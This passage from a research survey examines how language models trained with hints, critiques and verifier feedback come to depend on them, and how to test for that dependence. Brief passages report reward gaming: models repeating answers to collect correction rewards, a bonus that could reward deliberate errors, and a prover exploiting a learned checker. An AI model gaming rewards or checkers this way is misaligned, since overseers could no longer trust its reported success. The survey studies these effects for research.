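*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on measurement. Every ten steps, a stronger model reads the training records and revises the notes for each type of task. It tests each new note on reserved tasks against the old note and against no note. At most half of the groups for any task type receive that type's notes, so the model being trained always gets some practice without them. The stronger model begins to withdraw the notes once the success rate without them passes 50%.

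On ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 93.9% without notes. The control, trained with GiGPO and no notes, scored 86.7%, which Zhang and colleagues took from an earlier paper. Dropping the tests on reserved tasks lowered the result to 79.8%, and giving notes to every group lowered it to 86.0%. Using SKILL0's published notes unchanged throughout training gave 78.6%. This is evidence against fixed notes, but it doesn't test SKILL0's schedule, which removes them.

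Zhang and colleagues also trained three copies of the model for 20 more steps from each of several checkpoints between steps 20 and 80, one with the revised notes, one with the old notes and one with none. The copy with the revised notes was the most successful every time. The copies shared a starting point and a training length, so the notes probably caused the difference, but 20 steps is too few to show whether dependence on the notes builds up.

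QuestA and AutoScaffold both use partial solutions to mathematics problems as hints during training. QuestA follows a fixed schedule, revealing half of each solution for 100 steps and a quarter after that. AutoScaffold adjusts the share for each problem, giving more to problems the model keeps failing and less to those it can solve. Its average share rose from 28.7% to 33.7% in the first 100 steps and ended at 26.7%.

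When tested without partial solutions, AutoScaffold's model averaged 62.4% after 350 training steps. QuestA's model averaged 61.1% after 1,100 steps, and a control trained without partial solutions averaged 60.4% after 2,000. AutoScaffold also used general notes, so the adjustable schedule may not explain its whole lead. Both methods beat the control even though they were still revealing about a quarter of the solution when training ended.

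Shen and colleagues go further and argue against forcing the removal of every skill, because a model has limited capacity and a procedure it rarely needs may be easier to keep as a note than to learn. Their method kept a few skills on ALFWorld and almost none on search questions. This suits agents that will still have their notes in use. For an agent that will not, any skill the test does not retire is something the model still cannot do alone.

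### Choosing for each problem

A trainer can also drop the schedule and decide afresh for each problem. In *SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model first attempts a task without notes, then writes several candidate notes based on those attempts. For each attempt, let d be its per-token hint reliance on the note. If some attempts succeeded and others failed, a note scores

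U = ½(average d over successes) − ½(average d over failures).

If U is positive, the model makes further attempts with the highest-scoring note. Otherwise it continues without one. Nearly every task on which all the first attempts failed gets a note, but few tasks on which they all succeeded do, so notes become rarer as the model improves.

This score avoids a noisy test, which estimates a note's effect on a task by running the task with and without the note. When Zhong and colleagues ran this test twice for the same note and task, the two estimates had opposite signs 23% of the time with one attempt per condition and 16% of the time with eight.

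Giving a model unhelpful notes can be worse than giving it none. On ALFWorld, the model's unaided success rate was 94.8% with the full method, 90.3% when it wrote notes but never received them, and 85.8% when it always received the top-scoring note.

Zhong and colleagues then looked for signs that the model had absorbed its notes. With notes disabled, they tested later checkpoints on training tasks where notes had helped early on. Success rose by 29.6 points on ALFWorld, 65.0 on ScienceWorld (a set of simulated science experiments), and 16.6 on customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench. It also rose by 19.7 points on WebShop, but the confidence interval reached zero.

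These gains were measured without a control, and ordinary training would probably have improved performance on the same tasks. Some of the gain may also come from selecting tasks where early unaided attempts went badly. Comparison with the version that never received notes provides better evidence. Receiving notes raised unaided success by 4.5 points on the ALFWorld test tasks and by 3.6 points on WebShop.

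In the same study, Evolving-RL, a method that normally keeps its skills, clearly depended on them. Removing them lowered its WebShop success from 41.8% to 27.7%. GRPO without skills scored 36.5%, so the withdrawal harm is 8.8 points. Dependence on skills is therefore not limited to the smallest models.

### Removing skills from recorded solutions

When the training data consists of finished solutions, a trainer can remove the help before training begins. In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) started from records of real agents that had loaded and followed a skill document. They deleted the request for the document, its text and any remarks about using it, but kept the agent's later actions. They then fine-tuned one copy of each model on the edited records and another on the same records with the skills left in.

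They tested both copies on 348 tasks without the skill documents. A language model compared each answer with the starting model's answer and scored both from 1 to 5. The last column gives the change in the average score.

| Model | Skills in training data | Tasks with a skill request (%) | Preferred to starting model (%) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No fine-tuning | 16.7 | – | – |
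| Qwen3-8B | Kept | 44.5 | 58.9 | +0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | Removed | 2.6 | 82.8 | +1.23 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No fine-tuning | 33.6 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Kept | 59.5 | 35.1 | −0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Removed | 0.9 | 62.4 | +0.45 |

Keeping the skills in the data taught the models to ask for documents they would not get, and the larger model performed worse than before training. The comparison is well matched, but Liu and colleagues ran each version only once. The test also replayed recorded tool results and allowed at most three rounds of actions, so a model that asked for a missing skill had fewer rounds left for the task.

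Deleting the document could create an imitation gap, since the recorded agent chose its actions after reading it. Liu and colleagues limited this risk by deleting only skills with general procedures, such as how to debug a program, which a model can learn to apply from the task alone. The model cannot work out the facts in a document about a company's private software.

Training only on the edited records made the models less likely to request documents of this second kind. On tasks that needed one, the smaller model requested a skill in 13.2% of cases, down from 50.0%, and the larger model in 7.0%, down from 65.4%. Adding one unedited record for every four edited ones restored the original rates but reduced the larger model's gain in score from 0.45 to 0.22.

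## Replacing the missing checker with the model's own checks

A trainer can teach a model to produce a substitute for the feedback it will lose, whereas withholding feedback or withdrawing it in stages prepares the model to work with none. The model gets no outside information in use, but it can use extra tokens to check its own work. Models that weren't trained to do this usually lost accuracy when Huang and colleagues asked them to check their work, so most methods of this kind train the model to check.

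| Substitute | What the model learns | Where the labels come from | What it still needs in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging its own answers | To give a verdict, or to revise an answer that may be wrong | Comparison with reference answers | Tokens for a second look |
| Predicting feedback | To write what a critic, teacher or proof checker would write | The real feedback, recorded in training | Tokens for the prediction and a revision |
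| Writing its own tests | Often nothing new | Often none | A way to run the tests |

### Revising without a verdict

SCoRe is an early method for training models to correct themselves without feedback in use. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each mathematics problem. Between attempts, a prompt warned the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found. The wording was the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so it didn't reveal which. The method uses an answer checker only to compute rewards during training.

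In one example, the model has to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplies the numbers to get 192 and wrongly answers 1. On the second attempt, it replaces 8 with 1, gets 24, and correctly answers 3.

The table gives results, in percent, on 500 problems from MATH. The last two columns give the share of all problems on which the second attempt changed the outcome.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
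|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuning on its own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 61.8 | 59.4 | – | – |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Revision lowered the score by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 after, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. On the HumanEval programming benchmark, by contrast, Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe went from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts mostly because it fixed more failures.

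The natural comparison is with the model trained on single attempts. SCoRe's first answers score 1.8 points lower than that model's first answers, and its second answers score 2.6 points higher. The second attempt roughly doubles the computation, but revising can be a good use of the extra computation. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over 32 separate samples added 7.4 points, while sampling 16 and revising each one once added 10.5.

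Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts failed because the model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it, which gets as much reward on the training problems as real correction. SCoRe therefore begins with a stage that rewards only the second attempt and keeps the first close to the original model's behaviour, so the model still has mistakes to practise correcting. The next stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the first and second attempts.

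With α = 2, for example, a wrong answer followed by a right one gets a total reward of 3, two right answers get 2, and changing a right answer to a wrong one gets −1. If this total were also used to train the first attempt, the model would get more reward by making a mistake on purpose and then correcting it. First-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus, so there is no sign that the model learned to do this.

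### Learning to judge an answer

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* directly trains a model to judge its own answers. The model answers a question, and a program labels the answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference. The model then reads the question and answer, judges whether the answer is right, and receives a reward if its judgment matches the label. Each batch contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model that approves every answer is rewarded only half the time.

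*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* compares this with ordinary training on solving problems, using Qwen2.5 models. Solving accuracy is an average over six mathematics benchmarks. Judging accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on another model's solutions. All figures are percentages.

| Model size | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
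|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training the models to judge solutions taught them to solve problems about as well as direct training did. It also shortened their answers, with the 7B model using about a quarter as many tokens. Training them to solve problems, however, did not reliably teach them to judge solutions. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best solving scores, 22.7% for the 1.5B model and 40.3% for the 7B model.

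Training a model to judge solutions may also reduce exposure bias, since the model reads many wrong ones. When GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, the model trained to judge recovered from them more often than the model trained to solve.

The verdicts are still weak. At 7 billion parameters, a model trained to judge solutions scored only 0.7 points higher at judging than one trained to solve problems. Adding the 1.5B model's verdicts to a majority vote raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH500 but not at all on Minerva, another mathematics benchmark. Because the judged solutions came from a different model, the table also doesn't show how well a model recognises its own mistakes. The training data leaves out questions on which every sampled answer was wrong, where a model is most likely to have a persistent misunderstanding.

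### Predicting what the critic would write

A model can learn to predict critiques, which contain more information than verdicts. Song and colleagues trained a model to predict the critiques from their 235-billion-parameter judge. They kept the usual reward for both attempts and added a loss of −log π(c|x, y), where c is the judge's critique of answer y to problem x. The model can then learn from the critique of an answer even when the answer earns no reward.

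On first attempts without any critique, adding the prediction loss raised accuracy from 35.2% to 88.0% on Knights and Knaves, from 38.4% to 90.5% on Shortest Path, and from 52.3% to 56.7% on MATH500. Compared with the control trained on single attempts, the withdrawal harm is −50.7, −52.0 and −4.1 points. Predicting critiques evidently improved the model's problem-solving, even when it wrote no critique in use. Letting it criticise and revise its own answers helped further, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

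A model can learn from a critic no larger than itself. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) used the same model as student and teacher, and put the reference solution only in the teacher's prompt. The student learned to predict the teacher's feedback without seeing the solution, and in use it acted as both student and teacher. It did better with its own feedback than with feedback from the teacher that had the solution.

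That result is surprising, but the scoring method may partly explain it. When Klissarov and colleagues tested existing models, they counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. If they did the same here, the score still depended on a checker that knew the answer, while a user would have to choose which attempt to keep.

Training a student to predict a better-informed teacher also recreates the imitation gap. When the student cannot tell which of two mistakes it has made, it learns to name each as often as the teacher does, and to sound as confident as the teacher.

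The same approach works with replies from users. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), an assistant drafts a response, predicts the user's reply and revises the draft before showing anything. The training targets for its predictions are the user's actual replies to the drafts shown and a simulated user's replies to the discarded ones.

Proof checkers provide much more precise targets. In the Lean language, a program checks every step of a proof. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, trained models on 4.84 million proof attempts paired with Lean's verdicts and messages. One model copies out a proof and inserts the goals and errors it predicts Lean would report. Combined with a second model that gives only a verdict, it correctly predicted Lean's verdict for 87.8% of 68,932 proofs.

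Predicted messages were much less reliable for invalid proofs than for valid ones. On a balanced sample, their score for exact agreement with Lean's messages was 0.97 for valid proofs and 0.62 for invalid ones, where 1 is perfect. Used on its own, the message-writing model accepted 260 of the 1,002 invalid proofs.

Milikic and colleagues used the predictions to save training time when Lean was slow to respond. Training steps became 31% shorter, and the resulting prover solved 62.2% of test problems on a single attempt, compared with 62.4% when Lean supplied all the rewards. This is good evidence for using predicted feedback in training, but Lean still checked the final proofs, so it doesn't show that predictions can replace Lean in use.

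### Tests the model writes itself

A model with no tests can write its own, as a programmer would. It needs a sandbox when deployed, but no reference answers. However, the test and the program may contain the same misunderstanding. If a user asks for the positive numbers in a list and the model takes zero to be positive, its program will keep zero and its test may expect zero. Stroebl and colleagues used human-written tests to measure the accuracy ceilings, so their results don't show how much model-written tests would change those ceilings.

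In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) built a comparable test for arithmetic word problems. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model calculated 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82, but the correct answer is $18. Every equation is true, so checking the arithmetic finds no error. This was the case for 67.1% of the model's wrong solutions.

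The test changes one number in the question and compares the result of the written procedure with the model's new answer. With eggs at $5, the procedure gives 5 × 41 = 205, but the model's new answer is 450. This disagreement counts against the original solution. The method requires no training, only a program for the algebra and about one extra answer from the model.

Where the test applied, 60.6% of the solutions that passed were correct, compared with 31.6% of all solutions. The test also rejected 45.5% of the correct solutions, because a sound procedure fails the test whenever the model gets the changed question wrong.

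Detecting errors did not lead to better answers. Suppose a fraction π of the flagged solutions are wrong, a retry repairs a wrong one with probability R, and it spoils a right one with probability D. Retrying helps on average only if πR > (1 − π)D, or

π > D/(R + D).

In Hegde's experiments R was 12.3%, so retrying would have repaired about 66 of the 540 solutions flagged by a simpler detector, even if all of them had been wrong. None of the retry policies improved accuracy significantly. The model, LLaMA-2-7B, is old and weak. A stronger one would probably repair more, but the condition applies to any model.

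### More successes on the same problems

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured both how often a self-check helps and how many new problems it makes solvable. They trained models to stop recalling one of 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for shortest paths, then gave them a programming task that called for it. After each failed submission, the same model acted as a verifier and wrote a diagnosis.

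The recovery rate is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over the algorithms. Coverage is the share of algorithms that the model recovers at least once. The table gives both as percentages for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without hints.

| Source of the diagnosis | Recovery rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 50 |
| The model itself | 30.1 | 50 |
| A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.6 | 50 |

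Without step-by-step hints, the model never recovered ten of the 20 algorithms in any condition. Its average success rate on the other ten rose from 41% without a verifier to about 60% with its own diagnoses. The self-verifier made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but did not help it solve any new ones. When step-by-step hints gave it more information, the model recovered all 20 at least once.

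A real test suite still decided whether each submission passed, so the study does not show that a model can do without a checker. The self-verifier, which had no special training, commented only on failures. Some of the gain may also have come from the comments making the model try harder. Without a diagnosis, the model wrote less after each failure and sometimes gave up, and Zhao and colleagues did not test whether an uninformative comment would have kept it working.

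### When the solver and the checker share errors

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p = 0.6 and retries until it approves its own answer. If it approves right answers with probability c and wrong ones with probability f, the earlier formula for imperfect checkers can be written in terms of odds:

odds that an approved answer is right = p/(1 − p) × c/f.

Approval therefore improves accuracy only as far as the model approves right answers more readily than wrong ones.

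| Check | Approves right answers | Approves wrong answers | Accuracy of approved answers | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checker | 90% | 20% | 87% | 1.6 |
| Stricter separate checker | 45% | 10% | 87% | 3.2 |
| Self-check that shares most errors | 90% | 70% | 66% | 1.2 |
| Self-check that shares all errors | 90% | 90% | 60% | 1.1 |

More retries cannot raise any of these accuracies. In the last row, the model approves nearly everything it writes and is no more accurate than it would be without the check.

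The calculation treats all problems alike, but a misunderstanding usually affects every attempt at the same problem. Suppose the model misreads 30% of problems and always gets them wrong, and answers the rest correctly six times in seven. Its accuracy is again 60%. A self-check that caught all the errors on the remaining problems would raise this to 70%, but it would still approve wrong answers to the misread ones. An oracle would reject those answers, so the user would at least know that the model had failed.

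SCoRe's results suggest that most of a model's errors can remain after it tries to correct them. The model got 40% of the MATH problems wrong on its first attempt, and its second answer was also wrong on 86% of those.

Wrongly rejecting a right answer does less harm than accepting a wrong one, since the model can try again. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) analyse this asymmetry for verifiers that check each step. They prove that a model with only a small chance of writing a correct next step can still build correct solutions if a good enough verifier filters the steps. The rate of wrong solutions then depends on how often the verifier accepts a wrong step.

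In the earlier 50-step example, each step is wrong with probability 0.02, and the chance of a flawless solution is 36%. A verifier that accepts 95% of right steps and 20% of wrong ones raises that chance to 81%. If it accepts 60% of wrong steps instead, the chance is 53%.

The verifier also has to be trained on the situations its own decisions create. Balcan and colleagues construct a case where one mistaken rejection leads the solver to write something the training data hardly covers, where the verifier then accepts a wrong step. Training on the verifier's own decisions avoids this, much as DAgger does for imitation learning. But it requires either an expert to point out the first faulty step or a complete list of correct solutions to each problem.

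False acceptances again do more harm on hard problems. The Lean predictor of Milikic and colleagues accepted 97% of valid proofs and, judging by its overall accuracy, about 19% of invalid ones. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems, only 9% of the proof attempts were valid. At the same acceptance rates, about a third of the accepted proofs would be valid.

Training against a learned checker can further raise the rate at which it accepts wrong answers. As the prover trained partly on predicted verdicts, the share of its invalid proofs that the combined predictor accepted rose from 17.8% to 28.9%, even though Lean still supplied about 43% of the verdicts. In a separate run with the weakest predictor, the share reached 99.6%. In the example with p = 0.6, those three rates would limit accuracy to 89%, 84% and 60%, even if the checker approved every right answer.

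## Testing for dependence before deployment

Whichever method a developer uses to prevent dependence, they need to test whether it worked on the finished model. One such test is a feedback ablation, which removes or corrupts the feedback and holds everything else fixed. Finding all the feedback can be the hardest part, because some of it never appears as a message.

### Listing the signals

The list of feedback starts with what the trainer deliberately put in the prompt, such as hints, verdicts, error messages and tool output. It also has to include anything else in an episode that depended on whether an answer was right. In *MusaCoder*, for example, a rollout ends once a program passes its checks. A checker that picks one of several answers also belongs on the list, although it affects the score and not the model's input.

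The developer notes next to each signal whether users will have it, and the ablation removes only the signals they won't have. For example, if a coding agent's users will get crash reports, the agent keeps those reports in every condition.

### Four kinds of feedback

Suppose that a model answers, receives feedback and answers again. The evaluator runs the same problems under four conditions and scores the second answer.

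| Feedback | What the model reads between attempts | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| True | The same kind of feedback as in training | Accuracy with the help the model trained with |
| Absent | A neutral request to answer again, whether or not the first answer was right | Accuracy without that help |
| Irrelevant | Real feedback on another problem, with the same layout and a similar length | The effect of extra text, apart from its content |
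| Wrong | A reversed verdict or a false diagnosis | How far the model follows feedback against its own reasoning |

The feedback gap is the difference between a model's accuracy with true feedback and its accuracy with none. Testing the model with irrelevant feedback divides this gap into two parts. If accuracy is 70% with true feedback, 45% with irrelevant feedback and 40% with none, then 25 of the 30 points depend on the feedback's information about the problem. The other five come from receiving any feedback. If accuracy is lower with irrelevant feedback than with none, the irrelevant feedback has probably misled the model.

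A model that performs no worse when verdicts are reversed may be checking them, or it may be ignoring all feedback. If it is ignoring all feedback, correct verdicts will not help it.

Every condition has to allow the same number of attempts and tokens, because a second attempt can change accuracy by itself. The evaluator should also score the first answer, which is the only one many users will see. If 46% of first answers are right but only 40% of second answers are right when no feedback comes, the request to answer again accounts for some of the lost accuracy. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* warns against comparing success within several turns with success in the same number of independent answers. A model told that its earlier answers were wrong can rule them out, so the two measures differ even if the model has learned nothing from feedback.

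Irrelevant feedback takes some care to construct. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), the real feedback listed a model's earlier test inputs and the artificial bugs each caught. The placebo feedback used the same template, number of rounds and number of caught bugs, but matched bugs to inputs at random. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) used a less strict placebo, which showed the model another failed version of the same tool call. That version shared most of its tokens with the call that the evaluators scored, so the model could still copy from it. The paper suggests feedback from an unrelated call as the obvious improvement.

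*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) shows why an evaluator needs a control in which the model starts afresh, as well as a placebo. İşcan took 290 cases in which small code models had failed the public tests with all eight of their earlier programs, and gave each model four more attempts. The models solved 8 cases when the prompt included only the failed program, 11 when he added generic advice as a placebo, and 26 when he added actual test results instead. They also solved 26 when he showed them neither the failed program nor any feedback, so the test results helped mainly by making up for the harm of showing the failed program. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and had not been trained with feedback, and the advantage of test results over generic advice reversed in a small separate sample.

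### Which models to compare

A test for dependence needs to compare the finished model with at least two others, the starting model and a matched control. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) adds another control, a model trained on error messages from the wrong tasks. If this control does as well as the finished model, the benefit came from practice with the format or with repeated attempts, and the content of the messages contributed little.

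It also helps to compare two models that should not differ. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback* trained its single-attempt control under three reward rules that are identical when there is only one attempt. Averaged over training, two of these controls differed by about two of the 1,319 test problems, which gives a rough idea of the variation between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends this kind of null test and adapts its method from Kaplan (2026), who also used positive controls. A positive control for dependence would be a model the developer deliberately trained to need its feedback. If the ablation cannot detect dependence in that model, a clean result on the real model is little evidence that it does not depend on feedback.

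### An example with 400 problems

Suppose a developer tests three models on 400 problems in each condition.

| Model | With feedback | Without feedback | Feedback gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 45% | 5 |
| Control, trained without feedback | 55% | 48% | 7 |
| Trained with feedback | 70% | 40% | 30 |

If each score comes from a separate sample of problems, the variance of an accuracy p is p(1 − p)/400. The variance of a difference is the sum of the variances of its parts. The growth in the feedback gap, from 5 to 30 points, involves four scores:

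SE = √[(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.60)/400] = 0.049.

The gap grew by 25 points, with a 95% interval of about 10 points, or two standard errors, either way. The model clearly makes more use of feedback than it did before training.

It is less clear whether the model has become worse at working alone. Its unaided accuracy fell from 45% to 40%, but the interval for this difference is about ±7 points, so the true change could be anything from a 12-point loss to a 2-point gain. Against the control, the withdrawal harm is 8 points, and its interval, also about ±7, only just excludes zero. The large, well-established growth in the gap between aided and unaided accuracy came mostly from the rise in aided accuracy, so it does not by itself show that training damaged the model.

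Paired analysis can narrow these intervals without any new data, provided that the models answered the same 400 problems. As *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends, the evaluator calculates the difference d_i between the two models' scores on each problem i. For n problems with mean difference d̄,

SE = √[Σ(d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))].

Suppose the starting model alone solves 50 problems, the trained model alone solves 30, and the two agree on the other 320. The loss is still 20 problems, or 5 points, but the interval shrinks to about ±4.4 points and excludes zero. Pairing helps because problems that are easy or hard for both models no longer add noise. If the models disagreed on more than about 105 of the 400 problems, the interval around a 5-point loss would include zero again. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired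 method to more than two models.

The other remedy is to test on more problems. With separate samples of 400 problems, a real 5-point loss would produce an interval that excludes zero only about 30% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 1,530 problems per model, or about 620 if the analysis is paired and the models disagree on a fifth of the problems. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, automates these calculations and can account for correlation between models.

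A test that fails to establish a loss does not show that there is none. İşcan's comparison of feedback with fresh attempts tied at 26 cases each, and he does not treat the tie as evidence that the two are equivalent. To show that withdrawing feedback does little harm, a developer has to fix the largest acceptable loss before the test, say 3 points, and require the whole confidence interval for the loss to lie below it. If the true loss is zero and the models' results differ on a fifth of the problems, a paired test needs about 1,750 problems to have an 80% chance of meeting this standard.

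All these intervals assume independent results. If the evaluator collects several answers to each problem, or words it in several ways, the results for that problem are related and have to be analyzed as a group. *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions for this reason. It also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. The intervals also do not account for variation between training runs, which a developer can measure only by training more than one model.

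### Wrong verdicts and corrupted diagnoses

Li and colleagues ran much of this test on MulFeRL, their training method that adds criticism when every unaided answer has failed. They kept the trained models fixed, gave them one of several kinds of feedback, and let them answer once more. The table shows average accuracy in percent on eight benchmarks. GRPO is the control, trained without criticism. The 7-billion-parameter model is Qwen2.5, and the 4-billion-parameter model is Qwen3.

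| Feedback at test time | GRPO, 7B | MulFeRL, 7B | GRPO, 4B | MulFeRL, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one answer only | 39.6 | 46.3 | 61.2 | 68.4 |
| Correct verdict only | 41.4 | 47.3 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| Full criticism | 43.8 | 51.7 | 64.8 | 72.1 |
| Criticism based on a reversed verdict | 37.7 | 43.8 | 58.7 | 66.2 |
| Criticism with a corrupted diagnosis | – | 44.8 | – | 67.0 |

With full criticism, MulFeRL's feedback gap, calculated from unrounded scores, is 5.5 points for the larger model and 3.7 for the smaller one. GRPO's gaps are 4.3 and 3.5 points, although its training included no criticism. MulFeRL also scores higher than GRPO without feedback, so these results show no sign of dependence.

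Criticism based on a reversed verdict lowered MulFeRL's scores by 2.5 and 2.2 points compared with no feedback, and GRPO's by 1.9 and 2.5. Training with criticism therefore did not make the models much easier to mislead. A corrupted diagnosis lowered scores less than a reversed verdict did. Li and colleagues credit some of this robustness to the fixed slot where the model receives feedback. Without the slot, the reversed verdict lowered scores by 3.3 and 2.9 points, but these drops are less than a point larger than those with the slot, and scores vary by about a point between runs.

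The test's main omission is a neutral second attempt, with no verdict or criticism. The models gave one answer in the first row and could revise it in the others, so the measured gain from a correct verdict includes any gain from trying again. The test also lacked a condition with feedback taken from another problem. The difference between a correct verdict and full criticism is easier to interpret because both conditions allow a revision. For MulFeRL, the verdict alone provided only about a fifth of the gain from full criticism.

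Another of their experiments helps separate the effect of feedback in training from its effect in use. A 7-billion-parameter model that received only verdicts in both training and testing scored 43.1%. A model trained with full criticism scored 47.3% when tested with only verdicts and 51.7% when tested with full criticism. Training with better feedback and receiving it in use therefore each accounted for roughly half of the total gain. For the 4-billion-parameter model, training accounted for 4.7 of the 7.7 points gained. A user without feedback might hope to keep the gain from training, although the model in this comparison still received verdicts.

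### Separating training data from feedback

In *DeFAb*, Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026) plan to measure the two contributions in separate experiments. In a simplified version of their task, a theory predicts that birds fly, an observed penguin contradicts it, and the model has to add an exception. The exception should cover other penguins without affecting other birds. A program derives and checks everything that follows from the change.

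The first experiment varies the training data. One copy of a model learns from exceptions that the checker accepted. Another learns from the same prompts, but with validly formatted exceptions that the checker rejected. If the first copy does better, it benefited from the exceptions being correct and not just from seeing exceptions.

The second experiment varies whether a model receives feedback in use. The model proposes an exception and revises it once, with or without the checker's account of what the exception changed. Both versions allow the same number of calls and output length, and the feedback never reveals the hidden cases that count toward the score. Cooper and colleagues will run this experiment on a 7-billion-parameter starting model and on three copies trained on accepted exceptions, each with a different random seed.

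The analysis plan was fixed in advance. Intervals are calculated with tasks from the same source material grouped together. A positive result requires an interval entirely above zero, and an important result also requires a gain of at least 5 points. The training experiment will not go ahead if the starting model makes too few real reasoning errors, because there would be little to learn.

The October 2026 version had no results for either experiment. To detect dependence, the design would also need a model trained with the checker's feedback in its prompt, since none of the planned models is trained that way. That model could be tested with and without feedback, alongside a copy trained on the same tasks without feedback.

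### How the test can mislead

A model may do badly without feedback just because the prompt looks unfamiliar. When Li and colleagues made GRPO use MulFeRL's output format, with no feedback involved, its average score fell by 2.6 points at 7 billion parameters and 2.7 at 4 billion. Changing the prompt can have much larger effects. Cooper and colleagues gave six models the same 336 tasks in two prompt styles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 133 tasks in the first style and all 336 in the second, and every failure was an answer that broke the required format. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 273 in the first style and 38 in the second.

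Comparing the trained model with the starting model does not fully separate the effect of a changed format from that of a missing skill, because a model that has seen one template thousands of times may perform worse when the template changes. MulFeRL's permanent feedback slot avoids most of the change. Where that is impossible, an evaluator can try several wordings and count format errors separately. The evaluator can also give the trained model and the control brief practice in the new format. If the difference between them disappears after a few dozen examples, the format is a more likely cause than a missing skill.

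Leaving some feedback signals in the test causes the opposite error, because they can hide dependence. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on a single attempt. The evaluator deletes every feedback message but still allows up to three attempts and stops at the first correct one. If the attempts are independent, the measured accuracy is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. This is higher than the 70% that the model scored with feedback in the earlier example, so the test would miss the dependence.

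Some benchmarks cannot show whether a model depends on test feedback because they supply the tests, so they only measure its performance with that help. Scoring only the model's first program for each problem on hidden tests avoids this, as long as the prompt did not include the public tests.

### Warning signs during training

A full ablation needs a control model, which can double the amount of training. Some measurements are easier to take during a training run, but nobody seems to have tested whether any of them predicts early on how much withdrawing the feedback will harm the finished model.

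The simplest test is to track the accuracy of first attempts, which any run with several attempts already records. If first-attempt accuracy stays flat while final accuracy rises, the model may be learning only to use feedback. Song and colleagues describe this pattern in ordinary reinforcement learning with critiques. In *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback*, multi-turn models had a smaller shortfall on independent answers when later successes earned less reward.

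However, first-attempt performance can improve throughout training and still fall behind a control's. *MusaCoder* compares training with and without PrimeEcho, whose reward combines the first attempt's score with the best attempt's score and adds a bonus for early success. Without PrimeEcho, the share of single programs that were correct rose from 79.4% before reinforcement learning to 83.5%, compared with 88.6% with it. A developer checking only for a lack of improvement would have missed this five-point gap. A lack of improvement also doesn't always indicate dependence. First attempts by the 8-billion-parameter coding model of Gehring and colleagues didn't improve, but the control did no better.

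When the likelihood gap measured in PATS widens, feedback is affecting the model's predictions more. The evidence that the gap tracks unaided skill is weak, and the HiLL runs without a reliance penalty are a counterexample. Hint reliance rose in those runs, yet the models still beat the GRPO control when tested without hints.

A drop in expressions of uncertainty is the possible cause of harm with the best experimental support, because Kim and colleagues lowered accuracy by penalising such words directly. It is less specific as a warning sign, since answers in chemistry also became shorter while accuracy rose. The drop is more worrying if accuracy is also falling on problems unlike those in training.

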